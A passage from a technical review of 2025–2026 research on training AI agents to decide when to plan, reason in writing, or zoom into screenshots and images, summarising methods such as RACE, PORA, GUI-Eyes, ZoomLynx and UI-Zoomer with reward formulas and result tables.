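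The agent is a single language model that decides whether to plan without calculating any of these quantities. To plan, it starts its output with a marker that opens a plan. If it writes only an action, the old plan stays in its context. During reinforcement learning, the designer can subtract a penalty for the plan's tokens from the reward. Instability needs no separate penalty because it already lowers the task reward.

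Paglieri and colleagues used two text-based environments. In one, the agent looks for a target in a network of nodes and sees only the connections near its position. The other, Crafter, is a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. They first prompted a model with 70 billion parameters, without training it further, to plan at fixed intervals. It did best in both environments at an intermediate interval. In the network, the agent that planned at every step returned to the node it had just left more often than the others did. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so a plan seems to keep the agent on course as long as the plan doesn't keep changing. The best interval depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network when it planned more, possibly because the task was easy enough for it without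 plans.

When asked to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, it learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70-billion-parameter model. In each game, the larger model planned at a fixed interval, chosen at random from 2 to 12 turns. The smaller model could learn from these games how to write and follow a plan, but not when a plan is worth writing, because the intervals were random. The second stage used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains another model to predict the expected reward.

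The table gives average scores in Crafter, with output tokens in brackets.

| Model | Never plans | Plans every 4 steps | Plans every step | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, untrained | 0.343 (560) | 0.379 (11,511) | 0.349 (38,836) | not tested |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505) | not tested | not tested | 0.210 (10,819) |
| 8 billion, supervised stage only | 0.286 (992) | not tested | not tested | 0.343 (1,870) |
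| 8 billion, both stages | 0.298 (878) | not tested | not tested | 0.387 (1,714) |

Without the supervised stage, the option to plan made the smaller model perform worse and use more than twenty times as many tokens. With both stages, the model that could plan clearly beat the one that couldn't, and slightly beat the much larger untrained model.

Planning helps a model that has learned how to plan. The evidence that the model also learned when to plan is weaker, because Paglieri and colleagues didn't train the smaller model to plan at a fixed interval for comparison. They did have another language model judge the plans. By its judgments, reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 turns from 16% to 20%, and the share it abandoned for a good reason, such as an approaching monster, from 35% to 41%.

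In Paglieri and colleagues' early runs, penalties for frequent planning and long responses often led the agents to stop planning entirely, so the researchers removed them. A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model caused a different failure, in which the agent planned only once, at the beginning of the game. In a later test, a penalty on each token of a plan made plans rarer and shorter but hardly changed the score. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down a strategy it has learned. Hanna and Corrado's corridor agent likewise stopped thinking once its policy contained the right action.

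Written plans also let a person direct the agent. The trained agent never finished Crafter alone, but with plans from a person it mined a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts.

### Which thoughts do later actions need?

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful rollouts and deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn, leaving the actions and observations in place. At each later turn, they had the model generate its next action four times and counted how often it matched the original. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some was enough for several turns.

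Generating actions again for every turn of every rollout would be slow. Cheng and colleagues found a cheaper measure in the likelihood of the original action. For an action $a_j$ with $M_j$ tokens, they calculate the average log-probability per token:

$$\ell_j = \frac{1}{M_j} \sum_{m=1}^{M_j} \log \pi(a_{j,m} \mid \text{context and earlier tokens of } a_j)$$

If deleting some reasoning hardly lowers $\ell_j$, the model usually still produces the same action. A language model can score existing text in one pass but has to generate new text token by token.

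The training method, RACE, uses this measure to decide which reasoning to keep. It always keeps the first turn's reasoning. At the second turn, it deletes the reasoning and recalculates the likelihood of that turn's action and every later one. If any of them falls by more than 0.001, it restores the reasoning. It then repeats the test at each later turn, with the earlier deletions still in effect. The threshold is strict, since a token with a probability of 90% may fall only to about 89.9%, but small losses can add up over many deletions.

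Checking the later actions matters because a thought may not affect what the agent does until several turns later. Suppose the invoice agent notices at turn 4 that the supplier has changed banks, and then scrolls down. Without that thought, it would probably still have scrolled down, but it would have been much less likely to type the new account number at turn 7. The thought is therefore kept, unless the reasoning at a later turn repeats the point.

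RACE then trains Qwen3.5-9B on the results in two stages. In the first, supervised stage, the model imitates a stronger model's successful rollouts with the unnecessary reasoning removed. The second stage combines GRPO, which rewards success at the task, with more supervised learning. In each successful rollout, RACE marks the turns whose reasoning it could delete and leaves that reasoning out of the GRPO update so that success doesn't reinforce it. A separate supervised loss makes the model more likely to close the thinking block immediately at those turns. The signal to skip reasoning therefore comes mainly from supervised learning.

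Cheng and colleagues tested RACE on school science experiments simulated in text (ScienceWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop), simulated apps (AppWorld) and questions that require searching for facts (DeepSearch). They also adapted AdaptThink to long tasks by making its bonus for skipping thought proportional to the share of turns without reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent, with reasoning tokens per task in brackets. Ordinary training uses the same two stages without RACE's deletions.

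| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary training | AdaptThink | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 18.5 (2,210) | 74.6 (2,073) | 64.5 (1,252) | 73.3 (1,403) |
| WebShop | 15.6 (2,713) | 52.0 (2,702) | 44.6 (748) | 53.4 (535) |
| AppWorld | 46.2 (3,134) | 65.3 (3,545) | 68.7 (2,381) | 65.1 (1,900) |
| DeepSearch | 29.3 (1,281) | 35.8 (2,163) | 33.5 (1,481) | 35.0 (822) |

Compared with ordinary training, RACE changed the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points and reduced reasoning tokens by 32% to 80%. Almost all of the improvement in success over the untrained model therefore comes from training on the task rather than from RACE.

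AdaptThink did better on AppWorld, where it completed about 21 more of the 585 tasks but used 25% more tokens. Cheng and colleagues suspect that having only 147 training tasks made reinforcement learning less stable on AppWorld. They don't say whether their AdaptThink run started from a model that had already had supervised training, so the comparison with ordinary training is easier to interpret than the one with AdaptThink.

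RACE saved tokens in different ways in different environments. The trained agent skipped reasoning on 70% of turns in ScienceWorld, 56% in WebShop and 52% in AppWorld, but on only 6% in DeepSearch, where the saving came from shorter thoughts. In ScienceWorld and AppWorld, the remaining thoughts became longer during reinforcement learning. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to make violet paint. It planned at the start and tried to pick up the red paint, but couldn't because paint is a liquid in the simulation. The agent thought again, decided to pour the paint instead, and finished the remaining steps without thinking.

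Both parts of the second stage were necessary. When Cheng and colleagues followed the supervised stage with ordinary GRPO, reasoning on AppWorld grew to 8,574 tokens per task because the reward did not penalize it. When they kept the supervised loss but let GRPO reinforce the unnecessary reasoning as well, success fell on all four benchmarks, including by 7.4 points on WebShop and 8.4 on AppWorld.

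### Two rollouts from one saved state

RACE finds thoughts that an agent didn't need. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether more thinking at a given turn would have improved the result or saved compute.

In the main setting, an agent has 8,192 reasoning tokens for a task of up to 20 turns. Before each action, a controller gives it an allowance of either 128 or 1,024 tokens and subtracts the full allowance from the total. Over 20 turns, the agent can receive the larger allowance at most six times.

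To collect training data, Yan and colleagues save the complete state of a task partway through, including the environment, the agent's memory and the remaining budget. They then restore it twice. One copy gets the short allowance for the next action and the other gets the long one. After that, both follow the same policy to the end. The two results give

$$q = Y_{\text{long}} - Y_{\text{short}}, \qquad g = \frac{C_{\text{short}} - C_{\text{long}}}{\max(C_{\text{short}}, C_{\text{long}})}$$

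where $Y$ is the quality of the final result and $C$ is everything the agent processed from that turn onwards, including failed requests and repairs. Suppose both copies of the invoice agent eventually pay the right account, but the one with the short allowance first fills in the wrong form and uses 6,000 tokens in all, while the other uses 4,500. Then $q$ is 0 and $g$ is 1,500 / 6,000 = 0.25, because thinking longer made the task cheaper.

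The agent can't run both copies when it does real work, so the controller learns to predict $q$ and $g$ from the task so far. It chooses the long allowance if this score is at least zero:

$$U = \hat{Q} + \lambda \hat{G} - p_O O - p_H H$$

$\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{G}$ are the predictions of $q$ and $g$, and $\lambda$ is 0.05, so the quality of the result counts far more than savings. The last two terms are penalties for budget pressure. $O$ is the number of extra tokens in the long allowance as a share of the remaining budget, scaled down slightly as the end approaches. $H$ is positive if the long allowance would leave too few tokens to cover a short allowance at every later turn. With the full budget and 20 turns to go, $O$ is 0.10 and $H$ is 0. With 2,048 tokens and ten turns left, $O$ is 0.39 and $H$ is 0.016. Training starts with a weight of 0.05 on each term, which makes the total penalty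 about 0.005 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. At the last turn both terms are zero, since no later turns need tokens.

PORA trains only a controller, a network with between 2,400 and 4,960 trainable parameters, and leaves the language model that carries out the task unchanged. It doesn't use GRPO. The controller learns $\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{G}$ by regression, and learns the prices through a classification loss on which allowance did better. The reinforcement learning is in how PORA collects its training data. Rollouts under the current policy show which choice is better, the controller learns to make that choice, and the process can repeat with the new policy, which is called rollout-based policy iteration. Only the AppWorld controller went through a second round of data collection.

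Both fixed-effort baselines use the same agent. One always gets a short allowance, and the other gets a long one whenever the budget permits. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Setting | Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory stored as separate records | 155 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory searched by similarity | 155 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Recursive memory, one running summary | 155 | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
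| Programming | 126 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Retail customer service | 40 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 500 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

Always thinking long scored highest on recursive memory, by four questions. PORA scored higher than both baselines on the other tests, but its lead over the better baseline was only one task in programming, one in retail and two in mathematics. Its larger lead of 6.5 points on memory searched by similarity could also be chance, because the 155 questions come from only five conversation histories. When Yan and colleagues repeated the memory tests with two other models, always thinking long won in two of the four comparisons.

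The savings are more convincing. In programming, PORA used 50.6% fewer tokens than always thinking long, and in mathematics it made 31.2% fewer requests to the model, without losing accuracy in either. But in these two settings, the agent has already written a complete program or solution, and the controller only decides whether to revise it. That is simpler than deciding how much to think before each of 20 actions. On AppWorld, where the decision comes up that often, Yan and colleagues do not report a complete run of either baseline. PORA completed 30.9% of tasks there, compared with 27.3% for the best competing method.

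Yan and colleagues checked whether the controller had learned something from the pairs by shuffling the values of $q$ and $g$ among the saved states and retraining it. The number of programming problems solved fell from 93 to 83, fewer than with the short allowance alone. The controller trained on shuffled data also used 43% fewer tokens, so part of the drop may come from thinking less overall. Another variant, which predicted the result of each allowance separately and then subtracted, solved 92. The controller therefore needs training data that matches each result to its state, but it doesn't seem to matter whether it learns the difference directly.

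The evidence on the penalties for budget pressure is mixed. On memory searched by similarity, halving both penalties lowered success from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%, though these differences are uncertain because there were few histories. On AppWorld, removing the penalties would have changed only 3 of 6,245 final allowances. Hand-written rules also restrict when the agent may get the long allowance, and they often overrode the controller. Removing the prediction of quality would have changed the controller's choice in 2,951 of the 6,245 cases, but the allowance in only 1,002.

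### A fast policy and a slower planner

An agent may also need to think when it faces situations its fast policy wasn't trained on. *When to Plan*, published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal, isolates this case. The fast policy consists of four neural networks trained on a planner's solutions to half of the tasks, so the other half lie outside its training distribution. The planner finds good actions in both halves, but it is slower. Each action takes one unit of time and planning adds half a unit per planned step, so a 20-step plan delays the agent's first move by 10 units.

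A controller trained with PPO chooses between the fast policy and a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are a score for the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, each for the last four decisions. The score rises when the networks disagree, which tends to mean that the situation is unfamiliar. The controller doesn't receive direct observations of the environment, because it might then misjudge unfamiliar situations just as the fast policy does.

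The table gives the average time for planning and acting together. Lower is better.

| Environment | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Learned choice | Share of choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push: push boxes onto targets | 133.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 | 44% |
| DoorKey: find a key, unlock a door | 135.2 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 24% |
| Fetch: move a robot arm around obstacles | 132.4 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 77% |
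| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 | 19.3 | 51% |
| Navigation in open space | 140.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 20% |

The learned choice was fastest in all five environments. It helped most in Fetch, where the fast policy could handle much of the movement even in unfamiliar tasks, and in Box Push, where pushing a box into the wrong corner cannot be undone. Without the uncertainty score, the average time in Box Push tripled to 73.9. In DoorKey and Navigation, it rose by less than three units, probably because the controller could detect from the lack of progress that the fast policy was stuck.

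When all the tasks were familiar to the fast policy, the controller learned never to plan. It also stopped planning when the fast policy kept learning from the planner's actions, since unfamiliar situations gradually became familiar. When planning was penalized more heavily, the controller planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It therefore seems to have been better at learning when to plan than how far ahead to plan.

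These results depend on a planner with a perfect model of its environment, which an agent working in accounting software doesn't have. The unfamiliar tasks were new only to the fast policy, because the controller was trained on both the familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The baselines don't include a simple rule, such as planning whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which might do nearly as well without reinforcement learning.

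### Credit for a single thought

To learn when to think, an agent needs some measure of which thoughts helped. In Crafter, the agent receives rewards throughout the game, but in many tasks it receives a reward only at the end.

Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, train with this kind of final reward. At each turn, their agent either reasons in writing or uses latent reasoning, which consists of four internal vectors in place of words and is much cheaper, though people can't read it. If $f$ is the fraction of turns with latent reasoning, a successful rollout earns a basic reward of $1 + 0.3f$ and a failed one $-0.3f$. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

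$$p + 0.3f(2p - 1)$$

The reward favors latent reasoning on tasks the agent solves more than half the time and written reasoning on harder ones.

The reward doesn't depend on which turns have written reasoning. If one successful five-turn rollout has written reasoning before the first search and another has it before the third, both earn 1.24, so only success rates over many rollouts can show where written reasoning helps. If written reasoning at a certain turn raises success from 60% to 70%, it takes about 180 rollouts with it and 180 without it for the gap to be twice its standard error.

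The agent still learned a plausible pattern on most of the question sets. On one set that requires combining facts from several pages, it reasoned in writing on 56% of first turns and 25% of second turns, probably because it has to break the question into parts before it starts searching. On another set, Bamboogle, it reasoned in writing less often on first turns (25%) than on second turns (61%). With the larger search model, the adaptive version averaged 41.7% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for a version that always used latent reasoning. The adaptive version also had more training, which may explain some of the small gain.

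The likelihood measure in RACE evaluates each turn separately and needs no extra rollouts. However, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the same actions without the reasoning, and those actions may not have been the best ones. If the invoice agent's reasoning leads it to the wrong menu and it later recovers, that reasoning counts as necessary because the agent would have been less likely to open the menu without it. The method also only deletes reasoning, so if the agent skips a thought it needed, only the final reward can teach it to think there.

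PORA's pairs directly measure whether a longer allowance helps or hurts the final result, but they are noisy because Yan and colleagues run each copy only once. If the long allowance raises success from 60% to 70% and the two copies succeed or fail independently, the long one does better in 28% of pairs, the short one does better in 18%, and the rest are ties. In the second round of data collection on AppWorld, eight of the ten pairs had the same quality. So far, there is also little evidence that running each copy to the end is worth the extra computation. On recursive memory, a controller trained on final results scored 78.7%, and one trained on results from the current turn scored 77.4%, a difference of two questions.

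The experiments on RACE and PORA both use AppWorld, but their setups differ too much for the scores to show which signal is better. Cheng and colleagues trained the agent's language model itself and tested it on 585 tasks, while Yan and colleagues used a different model, which they left unchanged, limited its reasoning and tested it on 417 tasks.

Pairs also require an environment that a developer can save and restore. A developer can do this with a practice copy of the accounting software on a virtual machine, but can't restore the supplier's server or take back an email the agent has sent.

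## Deciding when to look closer at a screen or image

When an invoice total is too blurred to read in the model's first view, a closer look can provide the missing information, but thinking longer can't.

### What a crop adds and what it leaves out

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, usually have a fixed number of tokens for an image, so small details often disappear (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*). For example, a 4K screenshot of 3840 × 2160 pixels has to shrink to about 38% of its width and height to fit within Anthropic's standard limit. An icon 20 pixels wide then has about 8 pixels, less than a third of the width of one 28-pixel patch. A crop of 960 × 540 pixels, a sixteenth of the screen, fits without shrinking. It restores the icon's 20-pixel width and adds 35 × 20 = 700 tokens.

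Enlarging a crop adds no real detail, but it may make the existing detail easier for the model to use. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ZoomLynx* with a model that receives a plain crop and, if the crop is small, an enlarged copy. On questions where the tool had enlarged a crop, removing the enlarged copy lowered accuracy by an estimated 4.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0 to 8.7). Enlarging with a neural network showed no clear advantage over ordinary resizing. The network can also invent details, such as turning a blurred digit into a sharp but wrong one, so the model is instructed to check such details against the plain crop.

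Cropping also removes context, so the model may no longer see which window a button belongs to, or that an identical button exists elsewhere. *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with DiMo-GUI, which crops every screenshot repeatedly. On ScreenSpot-v2, a test with mostly ordinary-resolution screens, DiMo-GUI lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2% and increased the total running time from 36 minutes to 6 hours 43 minutes.

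In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that never received a whole image in full detail. The network saw one small area at a time, sharp in the center and coarser further out, and chose where to look next before it classified the image. Current agents usually start with the whole image, so they also have to decide whether to look again, as well as where.

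### Learning to crop a screenshot

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Eyes*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to decide whether and how to crop a screenshot before it clicks. (Other agents, such as iSHIFT and Metis, combine looking with other choices.)

GUI-Eyes works in two stages. In the first, the model receives the instruction and the full screenshot, proposes a click, and gives a crop size and a zoom factor. A crop size of zero means no closer look. Otherwise, the software crops the area around the proposed click, and in the second stage the model uses that image to choose where to click.

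In one example, the instruction was to set the fitting type to Gaussian in a data-analysis program. The model first proposed the point (1017, 628), 41 pixels below the target, and requested a 400 × 400 crop enlarged 1.5 times. In the enlarged crop, it clicked at (300, 180). Dividing by 1.5 gives (200, 120), and adding the coordinates of the crop's top-left corner, (817, 428), gives (1017, 548), which is inside the target.

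The reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final click lands inside the target and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards valid output. $R_{\text{tool}}$ scores the crop:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = 0.7\,e^{-1.5\,(d/\sigma)^2} + 0.3\,\frac{\text{area of the target inside the crop}}{\text{area of the target}}$$

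Here $d$ is the distance from the center of the crop to the target, and $\sigma$ is 1.6 times the target's diagonal. The crop in the example scores 0.99 for closeness and contains 78% of the target, so $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.93. $R_{\text{tool}}$ gives the model partial credit for looking in nearly the right place. With $R_{\text{acc}}$ alone, a group in which every click missed would provide no signal.

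To prevent unnecessary cropping, Chen and colleagues let a model that doesn't crop score for closeness, though it scores zero for overlap. However, for the same proposed click, a crop that contains the target adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the total reward, and the reward has no penalty for tokens or time. A correct final click is worth 0.6, so cropping increases the expected reward unless it lowers accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. The overlap term doesn't penalize large crops either. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the trained model crops, so it is unclear whether it learned to crop only when necessary.

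After training on 3,000 labeled samples, GUI-Eyes hit 44.8% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicking on elements in high-resolution screenshots of 23 professional applications. The original model hit 16.1%. GUI-Eyes hit 62.8% of text targets but only 15.7% of icons. Overall accuracy fell to 39.7% when training used only the closeness term and to 41.7% when it used only the overlap term.

Chen and colleagues also compared GUI-Eyes with fixed crops around the clicks of GUI-R1-3B, another model trained on 3,000 samples. The best of three crop sizes raised GUI-R1-3B's score from 30.2% to 40.2%. GUI-Eyes scored another 4.6 points higher, but it is a different model and may just be better at clicking. Forcing GUI-Eyes itself to crop every time would have been a fairer test of its choices.

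Scores on the benchmark have since risen. In April 2026, Tang and colleagues reported 67.8% using a rule for when to zoom and UI-Venus-72B, a model with 24 times as many parameters.

### Finding out whether a zoom was necessary

Teaching a model when not to zoom requires an estimate of how well it would do without zooming. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) get this estimate in *Look Less, Reason More* by having their 7-billion-parameter model attempt each training question about an image 16 times. The prompt requires a zoom in four attempts, forbids it in four, and leaves the choice to the model in eight. If the attempts with a required zoom are more accurate on average than those where zooming is forbidden, the method counts zooming as necessary for that question. Otherwise, including when they tie, it counts zooming as unnecessary.

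In the eight free attempts, the reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct, with a small adjustment for whether the model's choice agrees with this estimate:

| | Choice agrees with the estimate | Choice disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 1.08 | 1 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 1.06 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 × (−0.8) = −0.04 | 0.05 × (−1.0) = −0.05 |

Agreement is therefore worth only 0.02 when the answer is correct and 0.01 when it is wrong, and a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a correct one. The adjustment matters most when all the free attempts at a question succeed, because correctness then doesn't favor either choice. If the free attempts are split between zooming and not zooming, all eight attempts receive the same further penalty of up to 0.025, so it doesn't favor either choice.

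The estimate is noisy because it compares only four attempts with zooming and four without. If zooming makes no difference and the model succeeds half the time, the estimate counts zooming as necessary for 36% of questions. If zooming raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, the estimate counts it as necessary only 60% of the time. These errors should partly cancel over the 7,000 training questions, but the model can only learn which kinds of question tend to need a zoom. The estimate also leaves out the extra computation zooming takes, except that a tie counts against zooming.

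Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model instructed to always zoom or never zoom. GUI-Eyes lacks this fixed-effort baseline. The table gives percentage scores on five tests, two of which (HR-Bench 4K and 8K) use very large images.

| Test | Never zooms | Always zooms | Chooses | Share of questions on which it chose to zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 81.2 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 59.1% |
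| MMStar | 63.8 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 37.9% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 70.9 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 20.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 63.8 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 48.5% |
| InfographicVQA | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 14.6% |
| Average | 72.4 | 72.5 | 74.9 | 36.0% |

Always zooming was hardly better than never zooming, but letting the model choose when to zoom was better than both on every test. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned when a zoom helps. However, during training it practiced choosing twice as often as either fixed instruction, which may account for some of the difference.

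After an initial supervised stage, the model zoomed on 9.4% of questions in V* and 68.8% in HR-Bench 4K. Reinforcement learning raised the first figure to 59.1% and lowered the second to 20.1%. An earlier system, Pixel Reasoner, zoomed on 86.6% of the HR-Bench 4K questions and scored 72.6%, slightly less than the new model. Across all five tests, the new model zoomed far less often than Pixel Reasoner (on 36.0% of questions, compared with 65.4%), while its average score was only slightly higher (74.9, compared with 74.1).

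Li and colleagues also tried fixing the estimate before reinforcement learning began, and the average score fell to 72.1. They attribute this to the model's changing abilities, since a question that needs a zoom early in training may not need one later. But the fixed version also used a worse criterion, which counted a zoom as necessary if the model usually zoomed on that question, whether or not zooming helped.

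### Zooming needlessly and giving up too early

A model's accuracy may not reveal that it zoomed in on a headline it could already read, or that it looked once at the wrong corner of an image and then guessed. ZoomLynx lets a 4-billion-parameter model zoom in up to three times per question. At each step, the model can zoom, answer, or decline because the available evidence doesn't support an answer.

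Wei and colleagues first trained the model on more than 237,000 examples of when to answer directly, zoom, combine several crops, try again or decline. Some examples begin with the model's own failed crop, and a stronger model continues from there. The smaller model learns only from the corrected continuation, so that it learns to recover from bad crops without learning to make them.

Wei and colleagues then trained two separate versions further. One used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The other used GSPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and valid output and a penalty for zooming. To test both versions, they built a benchmark that includes 162 questions that need no zoom, 243 that need one and 74 that nobody could answer from the image.

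| | Before training | Supervised stage | Then DPO | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoomed when no zoom was needed | 75.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 20.4% |
| Zoomed when a zoom was needed | 83.2% | 87.1% | 88.4% | 83.1% |
| Declined an unanswerable question | 70.3% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 59.5% |

The supervised stage improved all three figures. Reinforcement learning then reduced needless zooms further, but the model also skipped more of the useful ones. It gave unsupported answers to 30 of the 74 unanswerable questions, twice as many as before. The penalty for zooming may have contributed, but the reinforcement learning data also contained no unanswerable questions, so the model had no practice on questions it should decline. An invoice agent trained this way might zoom less and then pay an amount it had guessed.

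Sarch and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a model stops searching too soon. They used VisualProbe, a set of questions about small objects in crowded, high-resolution images. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a zoom tool raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest questions from 42.5% to 53.8% within ten training steps, but accuracy had fallen to 50.0% after 200 steps. About three quarters of the original model's failures came from giving up or answering too early. Every attempt failed in 38% of the training groups, so rewarding correct answers provided no training signal in those groups.

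Persistent Exploration is a training method that intervenes when the model answers incorrectly. It deletes the final reasoning and answer but keeps the earlier crops in the context. It then inserts a few sentences telling the model to inspect a different area, and forces another zoom. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of budget, with a maximum of ten zooms. On average, about 20% of the failed attempts eventually succeeded, and the share of groups in which every attempt failed dropped to 23%.

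The model learns from the complete search and receives a separate training signal against each premature answer. Sarch and colleagues leave the inserted sentences out of the update because the model didn't write them. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 70.3% to 63.7%.

The model also learns to decide whether to accept an answer or try again, because after training it won't get feedback when an answer is wrong. In use, it zooms again if it assigns a probability of more than 50% to trying again.

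| Training method | Hardest questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| The same model, forced to use every zoom | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Extra attempts from scratch on failed questions | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent Exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |

Forcing the ordinary model to keep zooming hardly helped, so the model has to learn to use the extra zooms. Starting again from scratch helped more, but less than continuing with the failed crops still in view. When the limit rose from two zooms to ten, Persistent Exploration's overall score rose from 65.2% to 70.3%, while ordinary training's fell from 63.3% to 62.7%.

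It also wasted more zooms. Another language model reviewed the searches and found needless returns to the same area in 63.2% of them, up from 1.9% with ordinary training, though premature stopping fell from 23.8% to 9.7%. The reward penalizes repeated crops and extra zooms, but the penalty for extra zooms applies only to correct answers and grows slowly. Before weighting, the second zoom reduces the reward by 0.29, and the next eight together reduce it by only 0.36.

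Every VisualProbe question has an answer, so it usually makes sense to keep searching. But an agent with that habit would use up all ten zooms on an invoice total that is unreadable even at full resolution. An agent needs to practice on hard questions, where looking again is rewarded, and also on impossible ones, where stopping is rewarded.

### Rules that trigger a zoom

A developer can also write a rule for when to zoom. UI-Zoomer uses the model's uncertainty and requires no training. The model guesses the target's position eight times, drawing a box each time. The rule then adds two numbers between 0 and 1:

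$$S = \text{average overlap between the boxes} + \text{average confidence}$$

Overlap is the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If $S$ is above a threshold, such as 1.0, the agent clicks on the box that agrees with the most other boxes. For example, with an average overlap of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.9, $S$ is 1.6 and the agent clicks without zooming. If the guesses are scattered across a toolbar and the average overlap is 0.05, with the same confidence, $S$ is 0.95 and the agent zooms.

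The size of the crop depends on the spread of the guesses and the size of the boxes. The method first discards the two guesses furthest from the middle, so that one wild guess doesn't produce a huge crop. The model then looks at the crop once and makes its final choice.

With UI-Venus-7B, this raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%. At least one of eight guesses was right for only 58.2% of targets, so even always picking the best guess would have scored lower. The crop gave the model information that more guessing didn't. Choosing the crop's size mattered much less, since always using 30% of the screenshot's width and height gave 61.35%.

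On ScreenSpot-v2, where the model already scored 94.0%, the gain was only 0.9 points. Tang and colleagues also varied the threshold on this test with three models. When the rule cropped nearly every screenshot, the test time almost doubled, from about 5 minutes 50 seconds to 10 minutes 20 seconds, and accuracy was lower than with no cropping. A moderate threshold did better than cropping nearly always or never.

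A rule that zooms only when the model is uncertain can't catch a confident mistake. If the model reads a blurred 8 as a 3 in all eight attempts, the rule won't trigger a zoom because the answers agree. Zooming also may not resolve every uncertainty. Tang and colleagues show failures in crowded layouts where several icons look alike.

*GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule based on the target's predicted size, so the model doesn't have to learn when to crop. The model always predicts both a click and a box around the target. If the box covers less than 3% of the screenshot, the software crops to 70% of the width and height around the click. If the new box covers less than 1.5% of the crop, or touches the crop's edge, the software crops again to 50%. Reinforcement learning improves the clicks and boxes, with an extra reward when a crop brings the click closer to the target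 and a penalty when it makes the click worse.

They compared this rule with versions that let the model decide. All the results are for a 3-billion-parameter model on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Method | Accuracy | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Never crops | 37.0% | 1.50 s |
| Rule, at most one crop | 41.4% | 2.42 s |
| Rule, up to two crops | 46.4% | 3.05 s |
| Model decides whether to crop | 43.5% | 24.81 s |
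| Model decides whether to crop and how much | 43.4% | 32.71 s |

The rule was 2.9 points more accurate than letting the model choose and took about an eighth of the time. Two crops under the rule added only about 1.5 seconds, so most of the model's extra 20 seconds or more probably went into writing longer outputs. A small model making a single click can therefore take much longer to decide whether to look closer than to do it.

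On a 4K screen, the rule's 3% threshold is a square about 500 pixels wide, far larger than an ordinary button, so the rule must crop for almost every target. Cropping almost every time works well on ScreenSpot-Pro because most of its targets are tiny. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule can tell when a crop is needed. In *Look Less, Reason More*, where the questions varied more, always zooming brought almost no benefit, and learning when to zoom worked better.

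GUI-C² and GUI-Eyes both start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so their scores are roughly comparable. GUI-C² scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and GUI-Eyes 44.8%, a difference of about 25 of the 1,581 targets. GUI-Eyes scored higher on two easier tests, with 87.8% against 85.8% on ScreenSpot and 88.4% against 87.8% on ScreenSpot-v2. These differences are small and the two used different training data, so the scores don't show which way of deciding when to look closer is better. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-Zoomer reached 41.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro without training, and GUI-C² reached 50.8% after training on 4,824 samples.

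Both rules need tuning. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold and a crop scale for each combination of model and benchmark, and Li, Hao and colleagues compared settings on ScreenSpot-Pro itself, so the rules may do worse on unfamiliar software. The tests also use only single clicks or questions. They don't show how often an agent should zoom in during a whole task, where one missed click can take many steps to repair.

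### Reasoning before a click

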